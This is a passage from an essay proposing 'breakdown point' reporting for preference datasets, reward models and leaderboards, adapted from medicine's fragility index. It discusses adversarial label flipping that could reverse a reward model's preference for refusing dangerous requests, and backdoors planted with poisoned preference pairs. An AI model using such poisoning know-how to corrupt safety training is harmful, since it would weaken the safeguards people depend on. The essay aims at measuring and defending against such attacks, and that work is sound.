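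They also found that trials with an index of 1 had p-values anywhere from 0.003 to 0.039. They present this as evidence that the index hides important differences. It also shows that the index can't be a restatement of the p-value alone. For two groups of equal size, a rough formula explains what else is in it. If the groups differ by $d$ events, and there are $m$ events in total at an overall rate of $r$, the index is about

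$$d-1-1.96\sqrt{m(1-r)},$$

rounded up. In the trial with 1 and 9 deaths, this is $8-1-6.04=0.96$, which gives 1. Schröder and colleagues discuss a second hypothetical trial with almost the same p-value, in which 200 of 4,000 treated patients and 250 of 4,000 controls have an event. Here the formula gives $50-1-40.4=8.6$, so the index is 9. The index therefore combines the p-value with the size of the trial, and anyone with the event counts and group sizes can work it out.

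That combination may not be useful. The first treatment cuts the risk by almost 90% and the second by 20%, yet the second trial has the higher index. Dividing the index by the number of patients gives the *fragility quotient*, which is higher for the small trial (0.5%) than for the large one (0.11%). Counting label flips has the same problem, since a unanimous vote of 20 to 0 takes 11 flips to overturn and a narrow vote of 212 to 188 takes 13.

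The weaker correlation of −0.367 in the cancer trials can't be compared directly with the figures from the other two surveys. Suresh and colleagues measured how well a straight line fits, while the other two surveys correlated ranks. The relationship between the index and the p-value is curved, so a straight-line measure understates it. The lower figure is therefore not good evidence that the index is more independent of the p-value in cancer trials.

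Defenders mostly argue that the index is easy to understand. Li and colleagues say that clinicians without statistical training can grasp it. Suresh and colleagues cite a survey in which most physicians saw a bigger difference between p-values of 0.06 and 0.04 than between 0.04 and 0.001. An index might correct that mistake, since results at 0.06 and 0.04 would both be a patient or two from the significance threshold. Khan and colleagues recommend it alongside effect sizes and confidence intervals, and warn that a high value doesn't prove that a result is robust.

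A better explanation of the significance threshold doesn't satisfy critics of significance testing. Gelman (2017), in *Fragility index is too fragile*, calls the index a clever idea "built on a foundation of sand", because it still depends on whether a result is significant. This objection doesn't apply to a breakdown point for the sign of a reward difference or for first place on a leaderboard, because neither conclusion involves a p-value.

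### The same test for preference data

The critics' argument is correct for a simple majority, because a developer who publishes the vote and its confidence interval has already published the breakdown point. In the vote of 300 to 100, 75% of the labels favour refusing, so the breakdown point is 75% minus 50%, plus one label. A Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.10 gives the same percentage, since $\sigma(1.10)=0.75$. The vote count also determines how many flips would make the majority statistically insignificant, which is 81. The reply that people can't do the conversion in their heads is weaker here than for the E-value, because subtracting 50 is easier than taking a square root.

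This stops being true when some records affect the result more than others. Take two sets of 1,000 comparisons in which annotators graded how strongly they preferred the refusal, with negative grades for preferring compliance. Both sets have a mean grade of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the 95% confidence interval for each mean is about 0.04 to 0.16.

- In the first set, half of the grades are 1.1 and half are −0.9. Making the mean negative requires dropping 91 records.
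- In the second, ten grades are 10.05 and the other 990 are very slightly below zero. Dropping the ten is enough.

The mean and confidence interval don't show whether a conclusion depends on 9% of the data or 1%. The problem is worse for a reward model, because the confidence interval for its probe margin usually reflects the choice of test prompts or random seeds, not the training labels. A developer could run a hundred seeds and get a very narrow interval around a margin of 1.2 without knowing whether it would take 50 flipped labels or 5,000 to reverse it.

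The margin also isn't enough to determine how many annotators could reverse a vote when errors are clustered. In the earlier example, 20 annotators each chose refusal 15 times out of 20, and seven of them had to switch to always choosing compliance to reverse the vote. If 15 annotators had always chosen refusal and the other five had always chosen compliance, the vote would still be 300 to 100, but only six of the 15 would have to switch.

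A statistician could allow for clustering in the confidence interval by treating each annotator as one observation. That interval depends on how much the annotators differ, while the breakdown point depends on how many labels each of them controls. In the first case, all annotators have the same split, so the interval has zero width. In the second, it extends about 20 percentage points either way. The ordinary interval, which ignores who supplied which label, is the same in both cases.

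A conclusion that combines several comparisons can also be much easier to overturn than the overall majority. Suppose the 400 pairs are divided into ten topics of 40, and the conclusion is that at least half of the labels favour refusing on at least eight topics. If every topic splits 30 to 10, an adversary has to overturn three topics at 11 flips each, or 33 flips in total. If three topics instead split 21 to 19 and the rest have larger majorities, the overall vote can be the same, but two flips in each of the three close topics are enough, or six in total. Overturning the overall majority takes 101 flips in both cases. A place in a leaderboard's top five depends on several comparisons in the same way.

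### A confounder is not a wrong label

Epidemiologists can rarely look up an unmeasured confounder, so they judge an E-value against guesses or against associations from other studies. A developer can more easily make the kind of comparison that only 19 of 87 papers attempted, because a wrong label is in the dataset, where an expert can find it.

Preference data have confounders too, and counting label flips doesn't detect them. Suppose a better language model wrote most of the refusals in a dataset, and annotators preferred them for their clear prose. Every label accurately records what the annotator preferred, so an audit would find nothing to correct, and the vote for refusing would still take 101 flips to reverse. But the conclusion that people prefer refusals to compliance could be wrong, because they might choose the compliant answer if it were written as well as the refusal. The remedy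 is to collect comparisons between equally well-written answers, or to adjust for style.

Some of medicine's problems should be milder for preference data. Planning trials around a target fragility index would have increased the sample by 45% and 89% in two published examples. Schröder and colleagues object to planning trials this way because the extra patients might receive the inferior treatment. Extra preference labels cost money but rarely put anyone at risk.

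Selective reporting could be a worse problem for reward models than for medical studies. Anyone can recalculate an E-value from a risk ratio, or a fragility index from the event counts. For a reward model, the published figure is usually an upper bound from a search, and outsiders can't repeat the search without the data and a training budget. A developer could make a conclusion look robust without hiding any results, just by searching less thoroughly, because a weak search finds only large sets of labels that reverse the conclusion.

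## What to report, and whether to require it

A weak search is harder to hide when the developer lists what they tried instead of reporting only a percentage. The table below is an example entry for the reward model trained on 10,000 preference pairs, 400 of which concern dangerous requests. In the earlier example, its probe margin fell from 1.2 to −0.2 after 100 flips, but three seeds were too few to trust the negative sign. Suppose the developer has since run nine more seeds at 100 flips and the mean is still −0.2.

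| Field | Entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The reward model scores refusals above compliant answers, averaged over the probe set and seeds (margin 1.2) | Another conclusion would have another breakdown point |
| Probe set | 200 dangerous requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, fixed before training | A developer who picks prompts afterwards can get either verdict |
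| Operation | Label flips, with both texts left alone | Dropping records may take twice as many |
| Who chooses the records | An adversary who can see the data and the trained model. Random flips of 40% of all labels did not reverse the result | The same number of random flips would change almost nothing |
| Count | 100 flips | 1% could mean ten records or ten thousand |
| Fraction and denominator | 1% of all 10,000 pairs; 25% of the 400 relevant pairs | An attacker's share of the data compares with the 1%, an error rate on the topic with the 25% |
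| Upper bound and method | At most 100. One search: 25, 50, 100 and 200 refusal labels, most influential first, retraining each time. Margin at 100 flips: −0.2, standard error 0.09 | A weak search produces a flatteringly high figure |
| Certificate | None | The true figure could be anything from 1 to 100 |
| Training recipe and seeds | 2-billion-parameter model, all weights trained, one pass, fixed settings; 3 seeds, but 12 at 100 flips | Another recipe could give another figure for the same labels |
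| Expected errors | An expert relabelled 100 of the 400 pairs. 8 labels wrongly favoured refusing and 4 wrongly favoured complying, so the net estimate for all 400 is 4%, or 16 labels, give or take 23 | 100 flips is reassuring only if far fewer errors are likely |
| Date | December 2026 | A later search may lower the bound |

The errors already in the data could be enough to reverse the margin, even though the audit's range in the row on expected errors ends at 39 labels, well below 100. The 100 is only an upper bound on the smallest number of labels that would reverse the margin, and a better search might find a set of 30.

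A developer could describe the same results like this:

> Safety preference robust to 40% label noise (10,000 pairs, verified by retraining).

This is accurate if "noise" means random flips. But a reader who believes that 10% of the labels are wrong would infer a fourfold margin of safety, when one vague guideline that misleads annotators on 100 of the relevant pairs might reverse the result. A critic could mislead just as badly by saying that "1% of labels can reverse the model's safety training" without mentioning that those labels are a quarter of the dataset's labels on the topic.

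### What developers and evaluators publish now

Dataset creators often publish a datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions, including one about errors and sources of noise. Model cards, the short documents that accompany released models, give performance figures and the conditions under which they were measured. A developer can complete both without working out how many errors would reverse a result. Anthropic published an agreement rate for HH-RLHF, and the RewardBench leaderboards rank reward models by how often they pick the right answer. No leading preference dataset, reward model or reward-model benchmark appears to come with a breakdown point.

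The closest example is Oh's outside analysis of ten leaderboards, which does use the term "breakdown point". Reversing the order of two leading models requires removing, on average, 39% of the subjects in HELM MMLU, but only 17% of the datasets in a forecasting benchmark scored by squared error. These figures are for removing whole tasks, not for wrong labels.

Published results usually lack information much more basic than a breakdown point. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the source omitted at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the fields in their scheme. Where several organizations reported the same measurement,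 their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Developers who report different scores are also unlikely to agree on how many labels would reverse a result.

Guidance for evaluators mostly concerns those basics. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting evaluations in model reports, beginning with chemical and biological risks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and protocol. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the EU, covers how to choose and run automated tests but not how to interpret the results. It recommends checking automated scores against human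 judgements on a representative sample, which would let an evaluator estimate the number of wrong verdicts.

Statistical uncertainty gets more attention. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, including presenting scores without any measure of uncertainty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published statistical models for estimating that uncertainty and illustrates them with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. As the two sets of graded preferences showed earlier, a confidence interval of this kind doesn't indicate whether a result depends on a few records.

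### Article 15 and the NIST taxonomy

The EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty that covers data poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts to alter their behaviour. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on the training data. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The article does not set a level of corruption that a system must withstand, or require anyone to measure how much it can withstand.

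Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55 instead. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in both articles. If the EU ever adopts breakdown points, it will probably do so through the paragraph of Article 15 that requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

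NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers poisoning in far more detail. It describes label flipping, attacks on human feedback and certified defences, including splitting a dataset and letting small models vote. It distinguishes attacks that make a model worse in general, which ordinary performance metrics usually reveal, from attacks on selected cases, which are much harder to defend against. The number of poisoned records needed to attack one subpopulation is proportional to that subpopulation's size. This supports putting the 25% in the entry as well as the 1%.

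The taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because that depends on the application. So a company could carefully follow both the taxonomy and Article 15 without ever calculating a breakdown point.

### The case for a standard

Developers already publish accuracy, but it may not reflect the errors that matter. In Wu's experiments, swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The accuracy figure that a provider declares under Article 15 might hardly change if the model's preferences on a rare, dangerous topic reversed.

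A common format would also make results comparable. Vassilev and colleagues call the results of papers in this field "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods, and this is true of the poisoning thresholds collected earlier. A developer choosing between two annotation suppliers could test both sets of labels with the same probe set, recipe and search budget, and might find that a preference reverses after 100 flips in one set and 400 in the other. Both figures would still be upper bounds, but they would come from equally thorough searches.

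A calculated figure leaves less to judgement than a checklist, because two people with the same votes and the same search code should get the same count. By contrast, when five reviewers independently applied McGregor and colleagues' scheme to one benchmark, they agreed unanimously on only 117 of 196 items.

Publishing breakdown points might lead to better labels. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model "could inspire more thoughtful methods" of collecting them. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, sending specialist prompts to people who can judge them, and having mediators review responses. The Bradley-Terry fit could then weight votes by confidence, so that hesitant votes count for less.

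This incentive could easily lead developers to delete honest disagreement instead of collecting more labels. Suppose a developer doubles the number of relevant pairs from 400 to 800 with the same split of opinion. Reversing the label majority then takes 201 flips instead of 101, or 1.9% of the enlarged dataset, so the extra labels have made the result more robust. But the developer could instead delete the 100 labels that favour compliance from the original 400. The vote becomes 300 to 0, and reversing it takes 151 flips, or 1.5% of the remaining data. The breakdown point has risen by half without any new labels. A standard would therefore have to require developers to record which labels they removed and why.

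Rankings can be checked quickly, as the leaderboard check took minutes on a laptop. Huang, Shen and colleagues encourage users of leaderboards and benchmark contests to run it "before publishing results". That seems a modest request to make of a leaderboard site, given that thousands of people consult it when choosing a model.

Huang, Shen and colleagues' rule of thumb is less convincing. In slides for a talk on *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, they call a finding's robustness questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it, a threshold they take from Broderick's earlier work. Oh sets the threshold at 20%, for whole tasks. Neither figure transfers to preference datasets. A finding about a topic that makes up less than 1% of a dataset would fail the 1% rule even if every annotator agreed, because removing all the topic's records would leave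 no labels to support the finding. A standard should require the count and the denominator, but should not set a pass mark.

### Objections

A dataset supports hundreds of conclusions, so requiring one number per dataset would mean picking a conclusion arbitrarily. Attaching the number to a claim instead avoids this problem. A developer who writes in a model card that a model refuses dangerous requests has already chosen the conclusion, and readers can reasonably ask how many labels it depends on. Datasets that nobody has made claims about would not need a number.

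The breakdown point also depends on both the dataset and the training recipe, and a dataset's publisher doesn't know how other people will train on it. This limits what a standard can require of publishers. They can release label counts for each topic and each annotator, so readers can calculate the breakdown point of any simple majority. The figure for a trained model has to come from whoever trains it. A fixed reference recipe would allow comparisons between datasets, but the same labels might give a quite different breakdown point in a larger model, as the twofold gap between Wu's two reward models suggests.

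Upper bounds on a breakdown point fall as attacks improve, so a published figure goes out of date. Security tests have the same weakness, and dating the entry mostly solves it. But a developer who searches harder publishes a worse number than a competitor who searches less. A standard could remove that penalty by prescribing a minimum search, for example three ways of ordering the labels and a fixed number of retraining runs. It could also let outsiders submit smaller sets of labels that reverse the margin, so an entry of 100 would change to 40 if someone found a set of 40.

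Some security teams will worry about publishing the list of influential records. If the dataset is finished and safely stored, an outsider can do little with the list because they can't edit the labels. The list is more useful to a dishonest annotator who will work on the next batch, or to someone looking for the votes with the most influence on a live leaderboard. But nobody can confirm the upper bound without the list. Huang, Shen and colleagues could show readers the two votes that decided first place, and readers could judge whether those votes looked like mistakes. If the votes are already public, keeping the list private doesn't stop an attacker, who can run the same search.

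Developers can test conclusions that flatter them, such as "refuses to explain how to build a bomb", and leave out subtler requests where opinion was closer. Registering the conclusion before training helps, but only if someone else can see the register. Self-reporting has a poor record here. Reuel and colleagues found that where a developer and a third party had both reported the same result, the third parties gave 16.6% of the reproducibility settings and the developers gave none. McGregor and colleagues nevertheless plan to let benchmark authors score themselves without submitting evidence, on the grounds that authors know facts about their benchmark that outsiders don't. With breakdown points, a developer could use that knowledge to avoid testing the conclusions that rest on the weakest labels.

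Finally, a high breakdown point can falsely reassure people. A conclusion that survives 4,000 flips may still be wrong because the refusals were better written, and the same reward model may contain a backdoor that took a few hundred poisoned pairs to plant. The policy trained from the reward model may also behave differently from it. The entry could include a line stating these limits, but the history of the E-value suggests that many authors would omit or ignore it. This objection has no complete reply, and it is a good reason to keep the number out of press releases and safety grades.

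### Possible forms of a standard

A universal requirement, covering every preference dataset, reward model and benchmark, would cost a few hundred dollars for a small reward model and about $17,000 for one with 70 billion parameters. A large developer could afford that, but an academic group often couldn't. Compliance is a bigger worry than cost. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have been slow to adopt documentation they must fill in by hand, and most benchmarks lack far simpler information. Many developers would probably respond to a universal rule by running one random-flip experiment and adding a sentence to reassure readers.

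Rankings are a much better place for a requirement. Their conclusions are plain (who came first, or which models are in the top five), the analysis takes little computation, and refitting the ranking shows whether a proposed set of votes really changes the order. A yes-or-no benchmark doesn't even need a search, because the number of wrong labels needed to reverse a lead can be calculated from the size of the lead. For example, reversing a lead of 8 questions takes 5 wrong labels. Reuel and colleagues' software already gathers scores from public sources and flags missing information automatically. A similar tool could show how many wrong labels would reverse each lead, provided that both scores came from the same test settings.

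Oh would rather have conference submission forms prompt authors to describe how robust their result is, and have reviewers check whether a phrase such as "state of the art" fits the evidence. The proposal is modeled on CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials that makes authors disclose how they ran the trial without demanding new experiments. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers claim state-of-the-art results in their abstracts. In Oh's data on HELM MMLU, rankings were most fragile among the top ten models, where such claims are concentrated. A form is easier to ignore than a requirement, but a reviewer who reads "first place changes if two votes are dropped" will at least ask about it.

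For reward models, a curve of the margin against the number of flips is more informative than a single count. In the example, the developer has already measured the margin at five points between 0 and 200 flips, so publishing them all requires no new measurements. Readers could then see that the margin had fallen by more than half by 50 flips, and those concerned about declines well short of a reversal could apply their own limit. Adding the curve for random flips would make it much harder to write the misleading sentence about 40% noise. Each point on the targeted curve is still only the worst result the developer found, and a better search could lower the whole curve.

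Confidential disclosure suits developers who can't publish their preference data. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. An evaluator could receive the list of influential labels, retrain with and without the flips, and check the upper bound. In the example, that would take about 15 runs, 12 with the flips and three without. The same paper warns that pre-release testing is sometimes done under severe time pressure, so the evaluator would need the data weeks in advance. The public would have to trust the evaluator, which is still better than having to trust the developer.

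Releasing the data and code lets other people choose which conclusion to test, which removes most of the developer's room to pick a flattering one. Huang, Shen and colleagues got their leaderboard results from votes that the Chatbot Arena project had made public. The drawbacks depend on what the developer releases, and they can be serious for test questions, because other developers may train on them. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks out of 100 for how long they are likely to stay useful. Only two scored above 30, and both keep their test data confidential. The public version of one of them, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, scored 9, compared with 52 for the private version.

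Preference labels don't lose their value in this way, because developers intend them for training. The obstacles to releasing them are commercial secrecy and the privacy of users and annotators. A developer could withhold prompts that contain personal details and replace annotators' names with random codes, so that outsiders could still count how many annotators it takes to reverse a result. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the released pairs, but many could recount the votes on a topic that worries them, or refit the final layer of a small model, and publish what they find if flipping 20 labels reverses the result.
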